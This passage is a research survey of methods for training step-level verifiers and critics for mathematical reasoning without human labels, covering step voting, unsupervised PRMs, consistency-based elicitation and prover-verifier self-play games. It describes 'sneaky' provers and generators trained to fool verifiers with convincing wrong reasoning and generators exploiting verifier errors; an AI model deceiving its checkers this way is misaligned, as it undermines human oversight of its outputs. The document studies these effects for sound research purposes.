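Rahman and colleagues tested step voting on 8,000 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a larger and newer model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times without seeing the reference answer. That is about a million verifications. They compared several ways of turning these into training data:

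- An outcome vote takes the majority verdict on the whole solution and keeps one verification, chosen at random, that shares this verdict.
- A step vote takes the majority verdict on each step and keeps one verification whose marks match the majority on every step.
- Meta-critique uses no votes. The model verifies the solution once, criticizes its own verification for missed mistakes and false alarms, and then writes a corrected version.

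Suppose 12 of the 16 verifications reject a solution, nine because of step 2 and three because of step 5. An outcome vote has a one in four chance of keeping a verification that blames step 5. A step vote marks only step 2 as wrong, by nine votes to seven. Step voting can also fail where outcome voting succeeds. If the 12 rejections were split evenly between the two steps, each step would get six votes against it, so the step vote would accept every step even though most of the verifications rejected the solution.

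Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 verifications from each method. One version of the PRM gives only a mark for each step, and the other is a critic that explains each mark before giving it. The table shows their average F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of the training labels | Marks only | Marks with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
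| Meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome vote | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome vote, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step vote | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Verification with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Step voting did best in both columns. It beat verification with the reference answer by only 1.1 and 2.5 points, but it was ahead on all four problem sets in ProcessBench for both versions. Meta-critique gained less, but it needs only three passes through the model, compared with 16 for voting.

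Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer makes a verifier worse because it anchors the verifier on the outcome. The verifier then tends to pass flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and to blame sound steps in solutions that end incorrectly. For example, a verifier that knows the answer is 4 may check a factorization less closely if it leads to 4. The written-out solutions that Wu and Raghunathan showed their teacher model carry less of this risk, because a verifier can compare them with an attempt step by step.

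However, the comparison is uneven, because the verifier with the reference answer apparently checked each solution once, while the votes combined 16 checks. With one check each, the reference answer raised the score from 63.9 to 66.4. Rahman and colleagues report no PRM trained on the votes of verifiers that had seen the answer. Their experiment therefore shows that extra verification can make up for a missing reference answer, but not that reference answers do harm.

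Much of the final score also depends on the model that supplied the labels. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 52.2 as a critic with prompting alone. Training it on single verifications from the 32B model added 11.7 points, and voting added another 3.6.

To test whether the method needs a stronger labeller, Rahman and colleagues repeated it with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the verifier, so the same model wrote the solutions, checked them and learned from the checks. It scored 61.8 after training on single verifications and 65.1 after training on step votes. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can improve by agreeing with itself. However, the rise from 52.2 to 61.8 involved no voting, and the prompts may account for some of it because the verification prompt includes two worked examples of marked solutions.

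A score of 67.5 is higher than the 61.9 of GPT-4o as a critic and the 56.5 of a smaller PRM trained on PRM800K. It is lower than the 73.5 of the 7B PRM that the Qwen team built with consensus filtering.

### How independent are the votes?

Rahman and colleagues marked 788 steps by hand without seeing the machine-made labels. Single verifications agreed with their marks 76% of the time and step votes 89%, so voting removed a little over half of the disagreements.

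If the verifications were independent and each had a 76% chance of being right on every step, a majority of 15 would be right about 99% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the verifications share many of their errors. For example, the verifier could be wrong every time on 11% of steps and right 85% of the time on the rest. A single verification would then be right on about 76% of all steps, and a large vote on about 89%.

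Some of the remaining 11% may be the annotators' own mistakes, or steps on which reasonable people disagree, as Uesato and colleagues' raters often did. A sample of 788 steps can't distinguish between these explanations, and Rahman and colleagues don't report directly testing whether the votes are independent. If shared errors are the main cause, increasing the number of votes from 16 to 160 would change little.

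### Training on the probability of a mark

Some methods with similar-sounding names still need reference answers. *FreePRM*, for example, needs no step labels, but it derives its pseudo-labels from final answers. It uses what it calls a buffer probability to limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. It scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, 24.1 points more than a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels.

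Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor reference answers. They don't ask the model for a written verdict. They give it the problem and the solution, one step at a time, with a mark of "+" (correct) or "−" (incorrect) after each step, and read off the probability that the model assigns to each mark. For step t, let p⁺ₜ and p⁻ₜ be these probabilities, scaled to add up to 1. The score for the claim that the first error is at step j is

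S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σ log p⁺ₜ, summed over the steps t before j.

If the claim is that there is no error, the score is the sum of log p⁺ₜ over all steps.

Suppose that in the four-step factoring solution, the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.4 after the false factorization in step 2, 0.8 after step 3 and 0.9 after step 4. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.26, and steps 1, 3 and 4 share the remaining 0.20. The model's best guess is therefore step 2. Gadetsky and colleagues use this kind of guess, made for one solution at a time, as a baseline they call LLM-as-a-judge.

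They improve on this by scoring many solutions together. They join about 13 marked solutions into one long text. When the model predicts the marks on the fifth solution, its input already includes the first four with their proposed marks. The joint score is the average of the individual scores in this text. Language models can learn a task from examples in their input, so marks that consistently follow mathematical correctness make later marks easier to predict and get a higher joint score than haphazard ones.

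The PRM is a lightly modified copy of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. During training, it reads each solution separately and proposes a position for the first error. The original model scores the whole batch of proposals, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring proposals more likely. After training, the PRM judges each solution separately and needs no examples.

Labels can get a high joint score even if they ignore what the steps contain. If every solution in the batch has its first step marked "−", the model soon gives "−" a high probability after every first step. Marking every solution as free of errors works equally well. Gadetsky and colleagues saw both problems in early experiments. They added a penalty that applies only when solutions labelled in either of these two ways make up more than about three quarters of a batch, with longer solutions weighted slightly more. Changing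 the threshold did not significantly affect the results.

A second safeguard rewards the PRM for staying uncertain between positions. When this reward was too weak, the PRM became almost completely certain within 400 training steps and reached the highest joint scores, but Gadetsky and colleagues warn that such a PRM may have learned spurious patterns. The joint score is therefore an imperfect guide to correctness, even with the penalty in place.

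The penalty also rests on the assumption that a fair share of solutions go wrong somewhere after the first step. This is reasonable for the training set, which consists of the solutions in PRM800K without their labels, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately favoured convincing solutions with wrong answers when they collected it. If nearly every solution were correct, the penalty would push the PRM to flag errors that weren't there.

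### Better at finding errors, but than what?

The unsupervised PRM did much better than the judge baseline on ProcessBench, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The last row below, taken from Rahman and colleagues' comparison table, shows the same model prompted as a critic.

| F1 on ProcessBench | Grade-school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, one solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
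| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Same model prompted as a critic | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |

The baseline is weak because the judge has to choose a mark without first writing out any reasoning. When the same model can write a critique first, it does better than the unsupervised PRM on all four sets, though only slightly on three. The PRM takes much less compute to run because it produces no text, but its training recovered, at best, an ability the model already showed when it could write a critique.

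On Omni-MATH, the PRM located the first error in 34% of flawed solutions, compared with 19% for the judge. It passed only 48% of correct solutions, compared with 44% for the judge. Because it rejects more than half of correct solutions, the PRM makes too many completeness errors to be relied on by itself.

Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their PRM may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors. Its average F1 is about 48, compared with 56.5 for the 7B PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels, but the two started from different base models. Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a PRM on the human labels with the same model and set-up as their own. That would be a fairer comparison, but their ProcessBench tables include no supervised PRM.

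They also compare the twins on choosing the best of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Averaged over three test sets, the unsupervised PRM's choice was right 60.1% of the time and the supervised twin's 60.0%. A perfect choice would have been right 69.1% of the time. They conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly. However, the other eight supervised PRMs in the comparison all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including Math-Shepherd's, which is poor at finding errors. Since good and bad error-finders score about the same on this test, it can't show that human step labels add nothing.

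The PRM was more clearly useful with weak generators. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved 14.6% of problems with one attempt. With 256 attempts and a search method that used the PRM to choose which partial solutions to continue, it solved 31.7%, 6.9 points more than with majority voting. For larger generators, majority voting was hard to beat, and this search method made results worse.

Both research groups also used their PRMs to reward a generator during training, with some success. In Rahman and colleagues' test, training that instead rewarded agreement with the majority answer eventually collapsed.

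### Searching for truth by consistency

These methods belong to a wider effort to get true judgments out of a model without labels, which researchers call unsupervised elicitation. An early and influential example is contrast-consistent search, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It starts from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, one makes two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and feeds both to the model. A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal activations and gives each text a probability p of being true. Training the probe minimizes

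[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

plus a second term that rewards confidence. Without the second term, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything and be perfectly consistent. No label enters the calculation. The method relies on the premise that few other features in the model have the consistency that truth has.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this premise fails for contrast-consistent search, because arbitrary features satisfy its consistency condition. A probe can use any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an even number. It gives x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and are always confident, so the loss is zero, even though they don't depend on whether "Yes" is the true answer.

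The feature the probe finds then depends on which is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues found experimental settings in which unsupervised methods detected another prominent feature instead of knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces part of the problem to a preparatory step. Contrast-consistent search first removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the wording of "Yes" and "No". It then implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is the model's knowledge.

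The objection also matters for step labels, because agreement between votes, or between marks on different solutions, is a form of consistency. A verifier that rejected every step with unfamiliar notation could agree with itself perfectly, even when those steps were correct.

### Adding predictability

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to meet the objection by asking for more than logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels D = {(xᵢ, yᵢ)} that maximizes

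U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Trying every possible labelling is infeasible, so the method starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and resolves contradictions as they arise. It keeps every change that raises U and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, but less often as the search goes on.

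This is close to the joint score of Gadetsky and colleagues, and it has the same loophole, because giving every example the same label makes each label easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the contradiction term, every example got the same label in almost every run on a task of comparing two chatbot responses, but this rarely happened on a test of common misconceptions.

The method was tested on judging solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.0% accuracy when fine-tuned on its own labels, 78.1% with correct labels and 75.1% with labels from GPT-4o. Each label applied to a whole solution, so the result doesn't show that the method can locate a wrong step. The correct labels did take the steps into account, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had compared each solution's steps with the worked solution in the dataset.

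In another test, Wen and colleagues corrupted correct labels at random until they matched the accuracy of the labels from their method. Llama models did substantially worse with the corrupted labels as examples than with the method's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that the method's labels fit the model's existing understanding of the task better. If so, the mistakes among those labels also fit that understanding, and a verifier trained on the labels would probably repeat the mistakes.

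They also built a task on which the method was bound to fail. They decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because it can only find a concept that is already salient to the model, meaning one the model readily uses to organize the examples. Mathematical correctness is apparently salient for grade-school problems. When an olympiad proof has a subtle gap, correctness may be less salient than whether the argument looks like a standard one.

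Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave a Llama model two solutions to a grade-school problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was correct. In some runs, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's grammatical tense by less than 2. The drop was largest for the feature that was presumably most prominent to the model.

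Two of their other tests are relevant to checking mathematics:

- When the training examples contained only correct solutions, contrast-consistent search did significantly worse than with a balanced set. When they contained only incorrect ones, it did as well or better, which surprised the researchers.
- When they mixed the mathematics with political opinions that have no true or false answer, every unsupervised method was about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A verifier with this fault would give no warning when a step was beyond it.

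Canavan and colleagues used a substitute for internal coherence maximization that takes less compute. It repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels, and earlier work had found it about equally accurate. None of the methods let the model reason in writing before judging, whereas Rahman and colleagues' verifier does, so the failures may be larger or smaller in step voting. Canavan and colleagues also warn that people would most want such methods where they have no labels to test them with. This applies to step voting too, so a verifier could learn the wrong feature without anyone noticing.

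### What the base model has already learned from people

All of these methods start from a model pretrained on a large amount of human writing, including textbooks, corrected exercises and arguments about proofs. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats internal coherence maximization, debate and related methods as ways of maximizing coherence, which is the joint likelihood of the model's judgments. This amounts to choosing the set of judgments with the shortest description under the pretrained model, so the information about what counts as correct comes from pretraining. The paper calls the optimization unsupervised, but the full training pipeline semi-supervised.

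The pretraining text may also include PRM800K's step labels, since they became public before the release of any of the models that Rahman, Gadetsky and Wen used in their experiments. Gadetsky and colleagues state that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's training after pretraining used no step-level correctness labels, but this does not rule out such labels in the pretraining text. Their model and the verifiers of Rahman and colleagues had also been instruction-tuned, so pretraining was not their only training.

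Wen and colleagues used models without such later training, but they could not check whether Llama's pretraining data included their test examples. They point out that the data for one experiment, in which they trained a chat assistant, was certainly not in the pretraining data of the model they used. The assistant trained on machine-made labels matched the one trained on human labels on average, but scored lower on mathematics and coding. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were higher quality for those subjects.

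A result would be misleading if the pretraining data contained a test example. But a model can legitimately learn from people what a valid step generally looks like, and using that knowledge can save developers a lot of new labelling. The model learned it from mathematics that people had already written and, to some extent, checked, so the knowledge is likely to be least reliable on problems unlike any in that material.

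## Can a critic learn by catching planted errors?

Planting errors in correct reasoning could produce step labels with little effort, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. A critic would learn little from obvious errors, so researchers train one model to write misleading reasoning and a second to detect the errors, so that each improves against the other. But a model that tries to spoil a step may write something that is still correct, so the error has to be confirmed by something other than the two models. The best-known setups use an answer that the researchers already have.

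### A prover that always argues for "yes"

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set out the basic game for yes-or-no questions. One player is a prover, which corresponds to the generator. It sees the question x and sends a message z. The verifier reads the message and gives a probability for each answer. The verifier is trustworthy but too weak to answer reliably alone, while the prover is stronger but untrustworthy. Training lowers each player's loss:

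verifier's loss = average of −log p(y | x, z), where y is the true answer

prover's loss = average of −log p(yes | x, z)

The verifier's loss is lowest when it answers correctly, and the prover's is lowest when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. If the correct answer is yes, the prover lowers both losses by helping the verifier. If it is no, the prover can lower its own loss only by deceiving the verifier.

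In a good outcome, the verifier is both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can get it to output yes whenever yes is correct, and sound if no prover can get it to output yes when no is correct.

### Why the verifier has to move first

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in when each player fixes its strategy and when the question becomes known. In a game with a leader and a follower, a pair of strategies is a Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower responds as well as it can to the leader's strategy and the leader chooses with that response in mind.

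Suppose the prover leads, half of the true answers are yes, and the verifier can't infer anything about the answer from the question alone. If the messages carry no information, the verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give "yes" a probability of 0.9 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, the prover's average loss rises to (0.11 + 2.30) / 2, or about 1.20. The prover therefore does best by sending noise, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

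Now suppose the verifier leads, and the questions ask whether a number is composite. The verifier can commit to saying yes only if the message contains a factor other than 1 and the number itself, which it checks by division. For 8,633, the prover's best response is to send 89, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. If the number is prime, no message will get the verifier to say yes.

Anil and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the verifier fixes its strategy before the question is known. A pair of strategies is then an equilibrium exactly when it is complete and sound. The reason is that if any message could fool the verifier, the prover would send it, and the verifier would incur a loss it could have avoided by committing to a perfect test.

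The other orders of play fail in different ways. If the verifier already knows the question when it picks its strategy, it can give the right answer without learning to check anything. If the players move simultaneously, a complete and sound pair of strategies is still an equilibrium, but so is a pair in which the verifier ignores all messages and the prover has no reason to send useful ones.

The theorem assumes that a perfect test is among the verifier's possible strategies and that the players reach an exact equilibrium, but training neural networks guarantees neither. Anil and colleagues updated the two players in turn and looked for an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, which is easier to compute.

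Their experiments were small. In one, each image was a 10-by-10 grid containing a plus sign, and the verifier had to name the sign's colour. It could see only part of the image, and the prover sent a message indicating where to look. A verifier can do well in such a game merely by recognizing what the prover's messages look like when the prover is defending a false answer, a giveaway that Anil and colleagues call a tell. To rule this out, they froze the trained verifier and then either trained the prover further or optimized the messages directly. At least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were still right. The same attacks always worked on a verifier trained with a prover that only helped.

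### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, brought the game to written solutions. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. Depending on its prompt, the same prover acts as either a helpful or a sneaky one. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training data mix solutions from the initial prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
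2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against that verifier. The helpful role earns a reward for convincing solutions with correct answers, and the sneaky role for convincing solutions with wrong answers. A solution that the verifier scores below average gets −1 in either role.

Both models return to their starting point at the beginning of every round, so only the verifier's training data change.

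The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as right ones. Kirchner and colleagues confirmed this with separately trained attackers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round.

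Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round when the two had equal compute. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they say that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

Here too, by the end of the first round, a very small classifier could distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly, so the verifier could have learned to recognize style instead of correctness. By the last round, the classifier performed close to chance. Under a different reward that prioritized being correct or incorrect over being convincing, the two styles remained easy to distinguish, and the sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to fool the verifier.

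This verifier is an outcome reward model, so the helpful prover can earn a reward for a solution with a false factorization and the right final answer. The game therefore trains the verifier to resist persuasive wrong answers, but not to find a wrong step.

### The price of legible solutions

Kirchner and colleagues were mainly interested in legibility, meaning how easily a reader can check a solution. When they trained the prover for correct answers alone, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. To measure legibility, they gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The judges became slower and less accurate as training for correctness alone went on, but faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds of the prover-verifier game. In a pilot with ten people, sneaky solutions became harder to judge, but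 the participants saw the early rounds first, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot's design may be flawed.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested using one model to find the answer and another to write it up, and Kim and Lee built a game that does this. They first train a solver for correctness and freeze it. A translator then rewrites its solution for a small verifier, again in two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, and the sneaky one must argue for a wrong answer. The sneaky translator sees the reference answer, so it can tell which answer to avoid without solving the problem.

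On grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right, the solver with the faithful translator got 56.9%, and a prover trained in the original kind of game got 22.3%. The first two scores were almost bound to be close, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The more important question is whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check, and the evidence on that is thin. Kim and Lee observed that the rewrites were generally shorter and better structured, but didn't test them with people. They also acknowledge that the prover from the original game may have scored badly partly because that prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

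"Faithful" here only requires the translator to keep the solver's answer, and allows a different argument for it. Checking the translated steps therefore reveals little about whether the solver's own steps were valid.

### One round of Self-Play Critic

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moved the contest to single reasoning steps. In its method, Self-Play Critic, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct becomes a "sneaky generator" that rewrites correct steps to contain errors, and a second copy becomes the critic.

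Suppose the problem is to find the larger root of x² − 2x − 8 = 0. A round could go like this:

1. A third model, the solver, writes a correct solution. Its second step is x² − 2x − 8 = (x − 4)(x + 2).
2. The sneaky generator sees the problem, the first step and this step. It picks a type of error and rewrites the factorization as (x + 4)(x − 2).
3. The solver finishes the solution several times from each version, say eight. From the original step it reaches the reference answer, 4, seven times, or 88%. From the rewritten step it finds the roots −4 and 2 and answers 2 every time.
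4. The rewrite counts as an error only if the original succeeds at least 75% of the time and the rewrite never does. Both conditions hold, so the rewritten step goes to the critic.
5. The critic checks that 4 × (−2) = −8 but overlooks the middle term, which is now +2x instead of −2x. It accepts the step.
6. The sneaky generator gets +1 and the critic gets −1. If the critic had rejected the step, the rewards would have been the other way round.

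If the sneaky generator had written (x − 4)(x − 2) instead, the step would have been false, but the solver would still have answered 4. The rewrite would have failed the test and earned −1, and the critic would never have received it. The game therefore leaves out errors that don't change the final answer, and outcome labels miss those same errors.

The condition on the original step improves on an ordinary count of successful continuations. If the solver failed from the rewrite only because the problem was too hard for it, it would usually fail from the original too, and the pair would be discarded. Bad luck is also unlikely to produce a false error label. If the solver succeeds three times in four from a harmless rewrite, the probability that all eight continuations fail is about 1 in 65,000. However, a valid rewrite that reliably causes the solver to fail would still be labeled an error.

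The critic also judges unaltered correct steps, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything. The sneaky generator trains on equal numbers of three kinds of rewrite: those that failed the solver test, those that passed it but were caught by the critic, and those that passed it and fooled the critic. When Chen and colleagues left out the rewrites that failed the test, only 12.1% of the generator's rewrites passed it after training. The full method raised that share from 21.5% at the start to 33.6%, so even the trained generator failed to plant a usable error about two times in three.

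### How much the game added

The sneaky generator and the critic both start from manual step labels, although Chen and colleagues describe the method as eliminating the need for them. PRM800K contains many pairs of correct and incorrect steps that continue the same partial solution. GPT-4 explained how to turn the correct step of a pair into the incorrect one, and the generator learned from 13,000 such examples. To create training data for the critic, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B criticized steps from PRM800K, and GPT-4o condensed the critiques. Chen and colleagues kept about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels.

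The critic was then tested on single steps, half of them correct and half wrong. Its score is the average of the share of correct steps it accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so guessing scores 50. These scores are not comparable with F1 scores on ProcessBench. DeltaBench, the third test set, contains errors from the long solutions of reasoning models.

| Critic or PRM | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
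|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| After training on the labelled start | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| After one round of the game | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| After two rounds | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |

The critic ended up outperforming the model that wrote its first critiques, so it did more than imitate that model. Initial training on human labels added 8.0 points on ProcessBench and 18.2 on PRM800K, and the game then added another 6.9 and 4.8 points, respectively. The game clearly improves a critic that has already learned from human labels, but Chen and colleagues report no run that began without those labels.

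The critic also helped a generator while it was writing solutions. The generator wrote one step at a time and had up to five attempts at any step the critic rejected. This raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 78.0% to 83.0%, slightly more than the 82.0% from majority voting over five solutions. Combining voting with the critic gave 85.2%, compared with 84.6% for voting with the PRM trained on PRM800K. On the 2024 AIME, the same two combinations scored 23.3% and 16.7%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

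### Why evenly matched players helped

Chen and colleagues first ran a second round between the improved sneaky generator and the improved critic. The generator won only 13.2% of the games, and the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8 to 72.0. They then had the improved generator play against the original critic, and it won 32.5% of those games. Training the original critic on the data from both rounds produced the final score of 77.7.

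They suggest that the critic overfitted in the lopsided game and had little new to learn from it. The way they built the training data makes this plausible. The critic writes four critiques of each planted error, and training pairs a right one with a wrong one. In the first round, such pairs gave a score of 76.8, compared with 75.0 for unpaired critiques. If a critic judges each planted error correctly with probability 0.868, and its four critiques are independent, they will include both a right and a wrong verdict for about 43% of the errors. At a probability of 0.675, the share is about 78%. A critic that nearly always wins therefore produces few useful pairs, and they may come from a narrow set of steps.

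This comparison used only one pair of models, so it is weak evidence for a general rule about balance. It also shows that the contest doesn't keep improving the critic automatically. The researchers had to choose the opponents, and even with good choices, the second round added less than one point on ProcessBench.

### Who decides that a planted error is an error?

Chen and colleagues liken their method to self-play in Go, where AlphaZero surpassed human champions without using human knowledge in its training. The rules of Go determine the winner correctly even when both players are beginners, so a program can learn from its own games at any level of skill. Written mathematics has no such built-in check. Anil and colleagues used the true answers to their questions, and Kim and Lee, like Kirchner and colleagues, compared final answers with reference answers. In Self-Play Critic, the verdict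 depends on both a reference answer and a solver that is good enough to reach it.

The solver's ability also limits which problems the game can use. Chen and colleagues discarded every problem that a solver failed in all four initial attempts, and took about 90% of the training data from problems that it solved in one or two of the four. The critic therefore never practises on problems that are too hard for the solvers.

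Mislabelling a step does more harm in a contest than in ordinary labelling, because the sneaky generator is rewarded for finding steps that get mislabelled. If a valid rewrite derails the solver, it passes the test as an error, and the sneaky generator gets +1 when the critic correctly accepts it. Suppose 5% of the rewrites that pass the test are valid, and the critic accepts 90% of valid steps and 20% of wrong ones. The sneaky generator then wins with 23.5% of these rewrites: 4.5% are valid steps, and 19% are real errors that the critic missed. Valid steps therefore make up about 19% of its wins (4.5 out of 23.5), nearly four times their share of the rewrites. Further training would make such steps more common and teach the critic to reject them. Chen and colleagues do not report checking by hand how many of the rewrites were really wrong.

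*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, similarly concludes that when a verifier is used to train a generator, the damage from a verifier's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the generator can find the error and trigger it repeatedly.

Some self-play comes close to the conditions of Go. *Seirênes* (2026) describes an earlier self-play system, Absolute Zero, in which the feedback comes from running code. *Seirênes* itself has one model write misleading hints and then solve the problem despite them. This makes the model a more robust reasoner, but it doesn't train a critic.

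### Planted errors and natural ones

Even a genuine planted error is useful only if it resembles the errors that generators make on their own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, such as a wrong carry that turned 9,872 + 86,380 into 106,252 instead of 96,252. Each error was followed by a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. The models were trained to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

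The planted errors looked realistic. Wu and colleagues collected 100 faulty solutions from each model after ordinary fine-tuning and drew 10,000 planted errors for each faulty step. For gemma-3, a Google model, these draws included exact matches for 99% of the natural errors. But after training on planted errors, gemma-3 recognized 83% of the planted errors in multiplication and only 20% of the natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. The smallest drop in recognition was from 100% to 78%, for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, but the share of errors it went on to correct fell from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed, it repeated the natural error.

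Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context in a way that planted ones don't. A model makes an error where the preceding text makes that error likely, so it also tends to rate the result as plausible when it checks. An error inserted at random may be easy to spot even if the same wrong number occurs naturally elsewhere.

These were small models checking their own kind of work, with no opponent choosing the errors. An adversary should narrow the gap, since a sneaky generator gets no reward for errors that the critic notices. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that OpenAI's critic for computer code, which was trained on inserted bugs, caught many more of them than human reviewers did. But this training would be expected to produce a high score on inserted bugs whether or not the skill carries over to natural ones.

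Self-Play Critic gives a better test because its three test sets contain natural errors. For two of the sets, Chen and colleagues report results for correct and wrong steps separately.

| Critic | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After one round | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
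| After two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On PRM800K, the critic caught more errors and accepted more correct steps over the two rounds, but most of the improvement came from accepting more correct steps. On DeltaBench, all of the improvement came from accepting more correct steps. The critic caught fewer of the real errors there after practising on planted ones, and ended up missing almost half. Chen and colleagues cite the higher DeltaBench average as evidence that the critic generalizes to long reasoning, but the critic got worse for anyone who needs a verifier with few soundness errors. The planted errors may not be the cause, since the game used only short solutions and DeltaBench contains long ones.

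### Games with fewer supports

Some newer methods avoid asking whether a step is correct. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) cuts solutions into slices and trains a discriminator, a model that sorts texts by origin, to distinguish slices of reference reasoning from slices that the generator wrote. The two models train together, so the discriminator keeps up with the generator. Its labels need no human marking and no sampled continuations, but they record where a slice came from. A correct step by the generator counts as fake, and this happens more often as the generator improves. For a slice s, the ideal discriminator's estimate that it is genuine is

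p_ref(s) / (p_ref(s) + p_gen(s)),

where p_ref and p_gen are the probabilities of s in the reference reasoning and in the generator's output. If the generator came to match the reference reasoning exactly, this would be 0.5 for every slice, and the discriminator would be useless as a verifier. A successful prover-verifier game ends the opposite way, with a verifier that makes no mistakes.

*TraceForge* (2026), which trains a critic to distinguish genuine reasoning from generated imitations, shows how easily a critic can learn the wrong skill from such labels. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It still did well on new pairs of texts, but gave the generator nothing to learn from. The researchers concluded that the critic must be at least as large as the generator. Kirchner and colleagues found almost the reverse, perhaps because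 their small verifier learned from labels of whether the answer was correct.

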